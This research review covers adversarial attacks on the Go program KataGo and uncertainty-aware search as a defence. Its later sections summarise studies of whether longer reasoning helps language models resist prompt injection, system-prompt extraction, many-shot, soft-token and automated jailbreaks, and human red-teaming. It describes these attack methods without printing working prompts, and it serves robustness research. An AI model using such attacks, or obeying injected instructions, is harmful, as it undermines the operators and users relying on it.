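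Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, tried the gift attack by hand. It worked against KataGo with one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. A trained adversary can balance KataGo's search more precisely, which is presumably how it still wins at 512 visits.

In the cyclic attack, by contrast, the attacker can delay capturing the ring, so the decisive mistake may come many moves before the loss. The attacker also doesn't need KataGo to look closely at that part of the board, and benefits when it searches there less. The attacker can therefore compensate for deeper search in a way that isn't possible in the gift attack.

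The bamboo-joint attack fits this explanation, because the ring falls one move after the victim's final mistake. A position that the researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board fits it too. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning because it misjudged a ring. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5 percent. Four times the search can therefore correct a network's serious misjudgment of a ring, at least when there are few points left to play on.

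The attack that begins by passing fails at 4,096 visits, as the bamboo-joint attack does, but its failure is harder to explain because it uses an ordinary-looking ring about six points wide. The result surprised Tseng and colleagues, who had expected the attack to do better because they started its training from the finished cyclic adversary, which already worked against high search. Counting the moves between the mistake and the capture, as Wang and colleagues did for the original adversary, would show whether the capture also comes sooner after the mistake in this attack.

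In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the experiments, one reader suggested that the gift and bamboo-joint attacks delay the disaster just long enough for the network to miss it. KataGo's developer replied that the bamboo-joint attack is still a cyclic attack, and doubted that the particular variant an adversary finds means very much.

When the nine-round network used 4,096 visits, two of its attackers won 4 and 5 percent of their games, while a third won 59 percent. All three had trained against victims with at most 512 visits, so their training results gave little indication of which would keep working. Tests with only the first two would have made the network look nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

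Tseng and colleagues suggest that attacks may still work against victims that use more search if the attacks have more training, or if they start from an adversary that already beats a victim with a lot of search. Neither explanation covers every case, because the attack that begins by passing failed despite starting from such an adversary, while the attack on the May 2024 network succeeded with a similar start and training schedule.

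### The cost of attacking a victim that searches

Training an attacker takes more computation when the victim searches more. The bamboo-joint attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computation to succeed against a victim with 1,024 visits as against one with 256, mainly because each training game took more computation. Training directly against 65,536 visits would take far more, so the victim's search was increased only up to a limit during training, and the attack was relied on to carry over to higher visit counts.

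They define training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of its games without using more compute per move than the victim. The figures for any real network are upper limits, since someone may find an attack that needs less computation. For a win rate of 50 percent, the computation used to train the victim is always an upper limit, because a copy of the victim would win half its games against it.

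The attackers of the defended networks needed considerably less than that. Counting the earlier adversaries they built on, the attacker of the May 2024 network used about 9 percent as much computation as it took to train its victim, the attacker of the December 2023 network 13 percent, and the attacker of the nine-round network 26 percent.

Wang and colleagues had found that attackers needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate against a defended network than against an undefended one. They thought it plausible that much more of this training would make attacks on KataGo require too much compute to be practical. Later attacks did not follow this trend. Retraining the adversary took 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network and 1,098 for the December 2023 network, but only 293 for the May 2024 network. The researchers suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because of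 its lengthy training schedule and because it happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve, so the drop doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to attack.

Once a program has found an attack, a person may be able to copy it with little effort. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the December attacker's strategy against that network at 512 visits. The oblong ring was easier, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack. He had no computer assistance while playing, as with the original attack.

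Most of the defender's compute goes to finding attacks to train on. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. Finding attacks with less compute would therefore help the defence, because the victim could learn from a greater variety of them. The defence also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the nine-round network lost 66 percent of its games against the network it had started from, although it remained far stronger than any human.

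### Newer networks and untried defences

Tseng and colleagues tested networks only up to KataGo's May 2024 network, which has 18 blocks of layers. KataGo's first 28-block network came out that same month, but the researchers would have had to update their modified version of the program to attack it. KataGo's training site has since added stronger networks, including a 40-block one that began producing self-play games in April 2026 and was the site's highest-rated network as of July 2026. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, not from games against adversaries.

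In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a commercial service that analyses Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that they read complicated fights more accurately at about the same speed. The announcement does not discuss adversarial attacks. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design removes the weakness, but that transformer was much smaller and weaker. Tseng and colleagues also cite a separate project in which a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers handled cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some.

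The researchers think self-play is a likely remaining cause of the vulnerability. A network that only plays opponents with its own strengths and way of evaluating positions has little reason to explore unusual shapes, and may keep a method of judging groups that works everywhere except on rings. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of self-play, or using methods that try to approximate an unexploitable strategy, one of which has worked in Stratego. A defender could also keep updating the victim while an attacker learns to beat it, so that the attacker can't practise against a fixed target. None of these approaches has yet produced a Go program shown to resist a newly trained attacker.

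No attack on KataGo's 28-block, 40-block or new transformer networks appears to have been published. The most recent measurement of how much search protects KataGo from an attacker trained against it therefore seems to be for the May 2024 network, which still lost 56 percent of its games at 65,536 visits per move.

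## Tree search that tracks its own uncertainty

Networks trained against the cyclic attack still misjudge some rings, and tens of thousands of visits per move do not reliably correct these mistakes. Another approach is to have the search estimate how reliable each evaluation is. Basic Monte Carlo tree search gives an evaluation the same weight whether the position resembles thousands of training positions or none. With reliability estimates, the search could send more visits to uncertain lines or avoid moves whose value depends on them. KataGo could then defend a ring because its safety was uncertain, long before any search found the capture.

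The predicted chance of winning does not measure how reliable the prediction is. A prediction of 50 percent may rest on thousands of similar training positions, with each side winning half, while a prediction of 99 percent may rest on none. The relevant quantity is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned. More training could reduce it, unlike uncertainty about the roll of a fair die.

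*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) added an estimate of this uncertainty to the AlphaZero design. The method, EMCTS, treats the uncertainty of an evaluation as a variance, which measures how much predictions could differ while still fitting the training data. Even a program that knows the rules of its game perfectly has this uncertainty, because its value network learned from a limited set of games.

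### Estimating what the network has not learned

Nobody can compute this variance exactly for a large network, so researchers use substitutes:

- Counts record how often each position came up in training. A position that never came up gets the largest variance possible, which is r² for a quantity between −r and r. Large games have too many positions to list, so programs count short codes, called hashes, computed from the positions.
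- Random network distillation uses two networks with random weights. One never changes, and the other learns to reproduce its output on positions from training. On unfamiliar positions the two outputs should still differ, and the size of the difference serves as the estimate.
- An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The spread of their predictions serves as the estimate.

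Oren and colleagues used counts and random network distillation, and they mention ensembles as a popular alternative.

Novelty alone is not enough, because a familiar position can lead to unfamiliar ones a few moves later. EMCTS therefore trains another network to predict u, the total uncertainty that lies ahead:

u(s,a) = η(s,a) + γ² · Σ π(a′|s′) · u(s′,a′)

Here η(s,a) is the uncertainty of the move itself. The sum is the average uncertainty of the moves that follow, weighted by how likely the agent is to play them. The discount γ makes later results count for less when it is below 1. The network that predicts u can also be wrong outside its training data, so EMCTS uses the novelty of the position to correct the network's output.

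### Passing the variance up the tree

When EMCTS adds a position to the tree, it stores a value and a variance, and carries both back towards the root. The variance of a single pass is

V[ν] = Σ γ²ʲ · V[Rⱼ] + γ²ᵀ · V[v]

where Rⱼ is the reward after j moves, T is the length of the pass and v is the network's evaluation at its end. In Go the rewards contribute nothing, since the program knows the rules and the only result comes at the end of the game. With γ = 1, the variance of the last evaluation simply travels up the tree unchanged.

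The search must then combine the variances of many passes. If their errors were independent, 100 evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.30 each would have an average with a deviation of only 0.03. Oren and colleagues reject this calculation because all the evaluations come from the same network. They use an upper bound instead, which holds however strongly the errors are related:

√V[q] ≤ (1/N) · Σ √V[νᵢ]

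The bound is the average of the individual deviations, so the 100 evaluations still have a deviation of 0.30. This bound suits the cyclic attack, where most of the error does not average out.

In its selection rule, EMCTS replaces the average value q with q + β·σ, where σ is the bound on the deviation given above and β sets how much uncertainty counts. With a positive β, the search favors uncertain moves, which is useful during training because the agent learns most from unfamiliar positions. Oren and colleagues also train a second policy network for exploration, since the ordinary one could steer the search away from moves worth exploring.

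### From exploration to caution

The same deviation yields a cautious value if it is subtracted:

q − β · √V[q]

Oren and colleagues propose this to reduce overestimation, and suggest running the search with a negative β. Their experiments test only the optimistic version.

In an invented example, values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A leaves a ring undefended and has an average value of 0.95 with a deviation of 0.30. Move B defends the ring and has an average value of 0.80 with a deviation of 0.05. With β = 1, the cautious values are 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B, so the program defends. If the networks in an ensemble all make the same mistake about the ring, A's deviation might be only 0.02. A's cautious value would then be 0.93, so the program would play A and lose the ring.

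Caution also changes where the search explores. The last column below is calculated, as in an earlier example, with policy network probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.01 for B, c set to 1.1, and fixed estimates.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Visits to B out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 0.95 | 0.80 | A | about 6 |
| Cautious, A's deviation 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.75 | B | about 9,000 |
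| Cautious, A's deviation 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.75 | A | about 5 |

B scores higher than A whenever A's deviation exceeds 0.20. If 39 networks in an ensemble of 40 predicted a certain win after A and one predicted a certain loss, the average would be 0.95 and the deviation 0.31, so that one network would be enough to save the ring. If all 40 predicted a certain win, the deviation would be zero and A would score higher.

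How much protection β gives depends on assumptions about the errors. Oren and colleagues prove that, in their optimistic version, the true value lies below the upper limit with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β². Chebyshev's inequality, a general result about variances, gives the same figure for a lower limit on a single estimate. The guaranteed probability is zero at β = 1 and reaches 95 percent at a β of about 4.5. Move A would then score −0.40, which means the game is rated more likely lost than won. The proof also assumes that the predictions are right on average. A network that overrates rings in general violates this assumption, and then no value of β restores the guarantee.

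On the opponent's turns, a cautious search should also assume that the opponent picks the reply with the lowest cautious value for the program, because an attacker seeks out positions that the program misjudges. Otherwise the search would plan against an opponent who avoids uncertain positions.

### Experiments without an attacker

Oren and colleagues tested EMCTS on tasks where an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. In the first, the agent wrote programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, so a program is a list of memory addresses. It earned 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. Programs could contain up to 10 addresses, each chosen from 16, which gave about a trillion possible states. The harder of two assignments was to output the input unchanged. Its shortest known solution has six addresses and is one of roughly 16 million sequences of that length. Over 15 runs, agents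 with EMCTS found a correct program after far less practice than a plain AlphaZero agent. They did even better when the counts covered only a program's effect on an example input, because counting whole states made useless variations look new.

The second task, Deep Sea, is a square grid with the main reward in the bottom right corner. The agent moves down one row at a time, going left or right, and each step to the right carries a small penalty that discourages it from seeking the reward. On a 50-by-50 grid, random moves would find the reward about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The plain AlphaZero agent succeeded once, on the smallest grid, because its starting data happened to include a path to the goal. Agents with EMCTS solved grids up to 50 by 50. To see what the search contributed, the researchers also built an agent that explored with similar uncertainty estimates but did not pass them through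 the tree. It needed more practice than the EMCTS agents, and when it also had to learn how the grid worked, it solved the 40-by-40 grid in two of five runs and the 50-by-50 grid in none.

These results are good evidence that tree search can improve an uncertainty estimate, but none of the experiments involved an opponent. A grid does not change in response to the agent's mistakes, so an estimate that is right in most places is good enough.

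Vadocz (2024), a co-author of the current version of the EMCTS paper, tested EMCTS in *Exploration When Everything Looks New* on Tak, a two-player board game, with the agent playing against a copy of itself. Vadocz first tried random network distillation. The difference between the two networks shrank at about the same rate for positions the agent had seen and for those it had not, so it did not distinguish them. It also depended on how many pieces were on the board. Other inputs and network designs did not solve the problem.

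Vadocz then used two kinds of hash. One gave almost every position its own code. The other, SimHash, gave similar positions similar codes, so a new position could count as seen if the agent had met others like it. The agents with uncertainty estimates visited more distinct positions during training, but they ended up about as strong as an agent that explored at random. One agent, with exact codes and β = 0.5, may have been weaker, but Vadocz trained it only once and the others two or three times each. Vadocz tested the agents' strength only against each other, so we can't tell whether wider exploration made any of them harder to exploit. Vadocz suggests that directed exploration might help an agent find a way to beat a specific, much stronger opponent, which would make it useful to attackers too.

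### Distributions instead of averages

Bayesian methods give each move a probability distribution over its value, and pass the distribution of the highest value among those moves up the tree. Suppose two moves each have an average value of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If their errors are independent, the better one is worth 0.556 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.083, because the player can choose whichever turns out higher. This method accounts for selection bias, which ordinary maximising ignores.

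The result is wrong if the two moves share the same error, in which case the position is still worth 0.50 with a deviation of 0.10. Over ten levels of choices between two such moves, a Bayesian search that assumes independence would calculate a deviation of roughly 0.015, although the shared error would be as large as at the start. It would therefore become more certain about a misjudged ring as it looked further ahead. The upper bound in EMCTS avoids this, but it overstates the uncertainty where errors do cancel.

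Oren and colleagues cite a Bayesian form of MCTS that Tesauro and colleagues published in 2010, but classify it as tracking chance rather than gaps in what a model has learned. The same limit applies to distributional value networks, which predict a probability for each possible result instead of a single average. In Go, such a network could predict how likely each margin of victory is. If it gives 99 percent of the probability to wins in a lost position, the search sends a distribution up the tree that is as wrong as the average would have been.

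### What KataGo already does

KataGo uses two cheaper methods in matches. The first concerns the final choice. Instead of always playing the move with the most visits, KataGo compares moves by a lower confidence bound, or LCB. In its basic form, this is

LCB(a) = Q(a) − z · s(a) / √N(a)

where s(a) is the spread of the evaluations below move a, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and z sets the size of the margin. The bound protects KataGo from moves that look good after only a few lucky evaluations. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's creator found that choosing by LCB makes the program stronger in matches but slows its progress in self-play, so it is on by default in matches and off in training. KataGo's *Releases* report that a later, smoother version brought a mild further gain at low visit counts.

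The LCB formula resembles the cautious value, but the margin it subtracts from a move's average shrinks with more visits, even if every visit used the same mistaken evaluation. Suppose that z is 5 and both moves have a spread of 0.10. Move A, which ignores the ring, has an average of 0.95 after 9,900 visits, so its bound is 0.945. Move B, which saves the ring, has an average of 0.80 after 25 visits, so its bound is 0.70. The formula subtracts 20 times as much from B, even though A is the mistake, because the search has visited A far more often.

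In the second method, KataGo's network predicts the error of its own evaluation of each position, and the search gives less weight to evaluations with larger predicted errors. Suppose nine lines below a move end with an intact ring, which the network rates at 0.98, and a tenth reaches the capture and scores 0.05. With equal weights, the average is 0.89. If the network predicted large errors for the nine positions with rings, and the search therefore gave each of them one-fifth the weight of the tenth, the average would fall to 0.65, and the line that reaches the capture would have a real influence on the choice of move. If the network predicts small errors for rings, the average stays at 0.89.

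Tseng and colleagues used both methods in their evaluations, and the defended networks still lost. The evidence is strongest for the May 2024 network, because its attacker also trained against a victim with these settings and won more than half its games at 65,536 visits. Choosing by LCB and weighting by predicted error are therefore not enough to stop an adaptive attacker. The researchers did not repeat the matches with the settings off, so the results do not show how much the settings helped the victims.

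One observation suggests that LCB made some difference. Early in the work, the victims used it in the evaluations but not during the attackers' training, and the researchers found a large gap in strength between the two settings. They therefore turned LCB on while training the attacker against the December 2023 network, along with an "optimism" setting that steers the search towards moves that may prove better than expected. That attacker still won most of its games at 4,096 visits. LCB may thus have hindered an attacker that had not trained against it without stopping one that had, but this is hard to confirm because the optimism setting changed at the same time.

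### Whether the doubt appears where the attacker steers

Let v be the true value of a position, q the program's estimate and σ its estimated deviation. To be sure of never overrating a position, a cautious program would need

σ ≥ (q − v) / β

at every position that an attacker can reach. This is far too much to ask in the cyclic attack. A lost position that the program rates at 0.98 has q − v = 1.98, but no set of predictions between −1 and 1 that averages 0.98 can have a deviation above 0.20. With β = 1, even the greatest possible doubt would leave the position looking won.

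The program only has to choose the right move, which it does if the deviation after the careless move A exceeds the deviation after the defensive move B by more than (q_A − q_B)/β. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a game that it loses this way, so the candidate moves probably have nearly equal values. If A is worth 0.98 and B is worth 0.97, an extra deviation of just over 0.01 is enough at β = 1. The extra uncertainty can therefore be small, but it must appear in the positions the attacker steers toward and fall once the danger has gone.

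Some findings suggest that this is possible. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's networks react differently to complete and broken rings, so an estimator might learn to recognise rings as a special case. A cautious program would also tend to make unnecessary defensive moves like those that helped an early network escape the attack. In some games, swings in KataGo's estimate are also a sign that it is unreliable, but they often come too late for KataGo to save its group.

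The evidence against it is stronger. An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. People have beaten several separately trained Go programs with the cyclic attack, so training several networks does not ensure that one of them judges rings correctly. The trained adversary's attack worked less broadly. A version that beat one KataGo network did poorly against a much earlier one, so an ensemble of old and new networks might disagree about a particular arrangement of stones. But an attacker trained against the whole ensemble would be rewarded for finding an arrangement that misled every member, and people have apparently done this without such training.

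A novelty measure based on counts or similarity would tend to mark positions with rings as familiar, because KataGo's developers have added such positions to its training. Yet the defended networks kept misjudging new arrangements of the ring.

Vadocz's results from Tak point to the same difficulty. Among the positions Vadocz deliberately kept out of the training data, those from the opening soon counted as seen under SimHash. The exact codes correctly marked these positions as new, but after a few moves they marked nearly every position as new. In Go, an estimate like SimHash's could treat an unusual ring as familiar because it resembles ordinary groups. An estimate like that of the exact codes would raise the uncertainty of every move by about the same amount, which would leave the choice of move unchanged.

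KataGo's predicted error is the most direct approach, because it estimates how wrong an evaluation is, not how unfamiliar the position is. But it learns from self-play, where both sides use the same network. If neither side attacks a ring that can be captured, the later evaluations agree with the earlier ones and the network doesn't learn to predict an error. KataGo's *Releases* describe another rule with the same limitation. It makes the search try new moves more often when the moves already tried turn out worse than expected. In the cyclic attack, those moves usually turn out as expected until shortly before the capture.

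An adaptive attacker makes all of these gaps more serious. An uncertainty estimator that is right about 999 in 1,000 positions from ordinary games would be excellent by the usual measures, but the attacker looks for the remaining one. Against a cautious victim, the attacker gains by finding positions that are wrongly given a high value and a low deviation. The uncertainty is then another learned estimate that the attacker can exploit.

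### What caution costs

A program that avoids uncertain positions rejects good moves as well as bad ones. Caution should do little harm when the program is far ahead, since several moves then win. It does more harm in an even game, where the best move may lead to an unfamiliar fight. A program could be cautious only when it estimates that it is winning, which would be true for most of a game against the cyclic adversary. Nobody appears to have measured how the cautious value affects playing strength in Go.

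An ensemble of five full-sized networks would cut the number of visits to a fifth for the same computation, or about 2.3 halvings. At roughly 200 Elo points per halving, the program would drop about 460 points and lose about 93 percent of its games against the version with one network. Networks that share most of their layers would need less computation, but they would also be more likely to make the same mistakes. KataGo's predicted error adds almost no computation, because it is one more output of a network that the search already runs.

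Researchers have proposed search budgets that add visits where uncertainty is high, which would avoid the loss of good moves. Such budgets also reduce computation on positions that look predictable, so the quality of the uncertainty estimate matters even more. KataGo's example configuration, *gtp_example.cfg*, includes a crude version based on winning chances alone. It cuts the search to 40 percent of its normal length once the program's evaluation passes 0.95. The setting is meant to make play quicker for human opponents, and the file includes advice to switch it off for controlled matches. Leaving it on would make the cyclic attack easier.

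Recent work has concentrated on using uncertainty in training. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) aims to train with less computation. It uses a measure called the Label Change Rate to find positions with high uncertainty, and starts additional self-play from them. It plays out the search's second choices there and combines the results into less noisy training targets. The method might also make a network more robust if it produced more varied positions, but it would start from a ring only if it detected uncertainty there.

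No published work up to October 2026 appears to have trained an attacker against a search that uses the cautious value. A first test would need no new training, because KataGo can report the network's predicted errors for any position. Researchers could compare the predicted errors on boards from lost games with those on the same boards after moving one stone to break the ring. If the predicted error were no higher for the complete ring, neither weighting evaluations by it nor subtracting it could help. If it were clearly higher, the next step would be to build a cautious KataGo and train a new attacker against it. A new attacker would be needed because the victims that Tseng and colleagues tested had held up well against known attacks.

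## What happens to attack success when language models reason for longer

Testing extra reasoning in a language model takes less work than testing a more cautious Go program, which would require building the program and training a new attacker against it. An operator can ask a reasoning model to think for longer without retraining it. Zaremba and colleagues did this with o1-preview and o1-mini and measured how often attacks succeeded at different amounts of reasoning.

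Researchers hoped extra reasoning would avoid two problems with adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacks. Developers have to guess what attackers will try, and the training often makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, as it did with the KataGo network that went through nine rounds. Extra reasoning avoids the guesswork and generally improves ordinary performance. An operator can also reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

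Using more compute in training had not brought this benefit. Zaremba and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with more compute did, if anything, worse on tests of jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to produce content its developer forbids.

### Tasks and attackers

In the arithmetic tasks, the model has to solve a problem and ignore all the text between two markers. The attacker writes that text and tries to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The problems range from sums of small whole numbers to harder problems from the MATH dataset.

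The team used three main kinds of attack, each with a resource that they could increase:

- A many-shot attack fills the attacker's part of the prompt with examples of the behaviour it wants. The resource is the length of the attack.
- The automated attacker, a smaller reasoning model, learns from its failures. The resource is the number of attempts, up to 25.
- A soft-token attack replaces words with lists of numbers, which the attacker tunes using full access to the model's weights. The resource is the number of these lists or the amount of tuning. Ordinary users of a commercial model cannot do this, so it is a deliberately severe test.

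The table summarises what happened on each task as the model reasoned for longer.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Attack | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and MATH | One of three wrong answers | All three kinds | Success falls, often towards zero |
| Rules with one clear meaning | Break the rule | Many-shot, automated | Success falls |
| Question with an altered web page | Output a chosen word | Injected instructions | Zero in most settings |
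| Image recognition | Wrong label | Two fixed sets of misleading images | Accuracy generally rises |
| Harmful requests | Forbidden content | 35 known jailbreaks | Robustness rises almost steadily |
| Harmful requests | Forbidden content | Automated | Little change |

### Success rates that approach zero

On the arithmetic tasks, longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. On the web-page task, the success rate also approached zero beyond a certain amount of reasoning. In that task, the model received a factual question and a page containing the answer, to which the researchers had added instructions to output a particular word. They strengthened the attack by repeating these instructions. They also tried a longer version in which the model read several search results and only the last contained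 the injection.

An attack that fails in all 300 attempts of a test could still have a true success rate of about 1 percent. That rate would be low for a chatbot that solves arithmetic problems, but not for an agent that reads thousands of emails, any of which could contain an injection.

Extra reasoning helped against the stronger soft-token attack on almost every task, but with enough unrestricted soft tokens the attacker succeeded nearly every time. Tuning had pushed the numbers in these tokens to more than 1,000 times their normal size. Even with the size of these numbers limited, enough tokens remained quite effective at the largest amounts of reasoning tested. The defence was weakest when the user's problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. As reasoning increases, the success rate goes to zero for an attacker with fixed resources, but the experiments do not show how much extra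 reasoning would offset a given increase in those resources.

The image results are weaker evidence about attacks. The images were altered to mislead Google's Bard, not o1, although they fooled GPT-4V 45 percent of the time. Accuracy also improved on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain may come from better image recognition.

### When more reasoning first helps the attacker

On some arithmetic tasks, the attack's success rate rose before it fell as the model reasoned for longer. This was clearest when the attack aimed to make the model answer with seven times the correct answer. That attack failed when the model reasoned very little, and Zaremba and colleagues believe this is because the model had too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

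This explanation is plausible because the attack needs the model to do two things. It must adopt the attacker's goal and then carry it out:

P(success) = P(adopts the goal) × P(carries it out, once adopted)

More reasoning can make a model less likely to adopt the attacker's goal but more likely to carry it out correctly. Suppose that with little reasoning a model adopts the goal 80 percent of the time and then gets the required multiplication right 30 percent of the time, so the attack succeeds in 24 percent of cases. With moderate reasoning, those figures might be 50 and 90 percent, and the attack would succeed in 45 percent of cases. If long reasoning reduces the chance of adopting the goal to 5 percent, the attack succeeds in at most 5 percent of cases.

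A low attack success rate at low compute can mean that the model is too weak to do what the attacker wants. A test that compares only reasoning off with reasoning on could therefore show attack success increasing, even if still longer reasoning would have stopped the attack. Making the model answer 42 takes no calculation, so an attack with that aim more directly measures whether the model adopts the attacker's goal.

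### Requests without a clear rule

Extra reasoning did little to stop the automated attacker when it could choose its own wording for harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. A many-shot attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on the original requests and up to 25 percent of the time on a rephrased version, and more reasoning did not appear to help there either.

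Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The automatic grader compares the model's answer with the original harmful request. But one of the first things the attacker usually tries is to remove any sign of harmful intent, and the model's policy may allow an answer to the question that remains. One answer that the grader marked as a failure described in general terms how people had concealed plagiarism in the past, and the researchers found nothing illegal in it. If the policy permits such an answer, thinking for longer gives the model no reason to refuse.

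The results with known jailbreaks support this explanation. The team used the same grader with 60 harmful requests and 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10 percent of answers, which approximates an attacker who already knows the best jailbreaks for that request. Robustness by this measure rose almost steadily as the model reasoned for longer, so the model was able to use extra reasoning on harmful requests, at least against attacks written in advance.

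However, the team reached this explanation after looking at samples, and they do not report how many of the attacker's successes a human judge would count as violations. Experts could test it by regrading the answers at each level of reasoning. If the explanation is right, the share of real violations should fall as reasoning increases, while the share of borderline answers stays level. An operator may also care more about whether an answer helps someone do harm than whether it breaks the policy, and a disguised request can still obtain useful information.

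### Human attackers

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview, trying to get forbidden content in four categories: erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They did not know which of five reasoning levels they were testing, and the team rotated them among the levels to vary the tactics used at each one. Expert judges decided which answers broke the policy.

In the first phase, the testers attacked each level until they had 20 different successful prompts for it. In the second, the team tested each level with the 80 successful prompts collected from the other four.

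| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

A tester needs about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, which is a modest obstacle. If every attempt at a given level were equally likely to succeed, the tester would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 7 attempts at the lowest level and 15 at the highest.

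The averages are also uncertain because each comes from only 20 successes, which under the same assumption makes the standard error about a fifth of each average. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is probably real, but the results for the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

The decline in the last row may overstate the benefit of longer reasoning. The 80 prompts tested at the lowest reasoning level had all worked against a model that reasoned for longer, and those tested at the highest level had all worked against a model that reasoned less. If it takes a better prompt to beat a model that reasons for longer, the prompts tested at the lowest level were better. Even so, about one in five prompts written against lower levels worked at the highest.

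### Open models with a forced reasoning budget

OpenAI did not publish in detail how it made its models reason for longer, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. (The lead author is Tong Wu, not the David Wu who created KataGo.)

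They used a method called budget forcing. When the model's reasoning reaches a set number of tokens, the software ends it and prompts the model for a final answer. If the model tries to finish earlier, the software adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. The researchers varied the budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens and tested three kinds of attack:

- For prompt injection, they hid an unrelated question in the data for 500 tasks and told the model not to follow any instructions in the data.
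- For prompt extraction, they used 570 attempts to make the model reveal a secret passcode from its own instructions. The prompt told the model to keep such information confidential.
- For harmful requests, they used 450 prompts in 45 categories, with no written rule. A second language model judged whether the answer was a refusal.

The table gives examples of the share of attacks that a model resisted.

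| Attack | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

Most of the models resisted injection and extraction better when they reasoned for longer, but none changed much on harmful requests. For QwQ-32B, the injection's success rate dropped from about 65 to 25 percent as the reasoning budget grew 160-fold. By the formula used for KataGo, this is a gain of about 40 Elo points per doubling of the budget, roughly the same as the June 2022 network's gain against the cyclic adversary. The language-model test has no baseline like the one in Go, where the network plays a weaker copy of itself, so we can't tell from this number alone whether 40 points per doubling is slow for this task.

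The replication makes it much less likely that the effect is peculiar to OpenAI's models. But the 12 models are not 12 independent confirmations, because ten are Alibaba's Qwen models or derived from them. Part of the gain may also come from letting the model finish reasoning. A model stopped after 100 tokens may not have finished restating its instructions, so the shortest budgets measure interrupted reasoning rather than brief reasoning.

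The attacks did not adapt to the model. The hidden questions in the injection test were harmless, such as what a book is made of, and nobody had tuned their wording to persuade the model. Wu and colleagues judge only the final answer, and the trend reverses if an attacker can exploit the reasoning itself.

Extra reasoning made no difference on the harmful requests, even though these were direct and undisguised. Zaremba and colleagues' explanation, a mismatch between a disguised question and its grader, therefore cannot account for all the results. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous. But the two tests that improved also had the rule written in the prompt, while the harmful-request test relied on what the model had learned in training. Running that test with a written policy would show whether the ambiguity or the missing rule is responsible.

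### Claude models with reasoning off and on

The models in these experiments are now old. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests done before release, compares prompt injection results for newer models with reasoning (which Anthropic calls "thinking") switched off and on.

The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. It made 200 attempts in each scenario. For coding, Shade had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. For computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, it practised directly on the test scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The figures below are for the models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

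| Test | Model | Successful attempts, thinking off | Successful attempts, thinking on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% | 38 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.29% | 0.31% | 6 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.41% | 0.56% | 8 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 6.21% | 7.14% | 9 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
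| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 6.04% | 2.25% | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.39% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 31.5% | 60 of 129 | 81 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 1.01% | 0.93% | 7 of 129 | 9 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 4.30% | 3.70% | 15 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

With thinking, the attack success rate was clearly lower in two of the nine comparisons, Opus 4.8 in coding and Sonnet 5 in computer use, and clearly higher in one, Opus 4.8 in the browser. The other six differences are small enough to be chance. For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the rate by more than half in coding and nearly doubled it in the browser.

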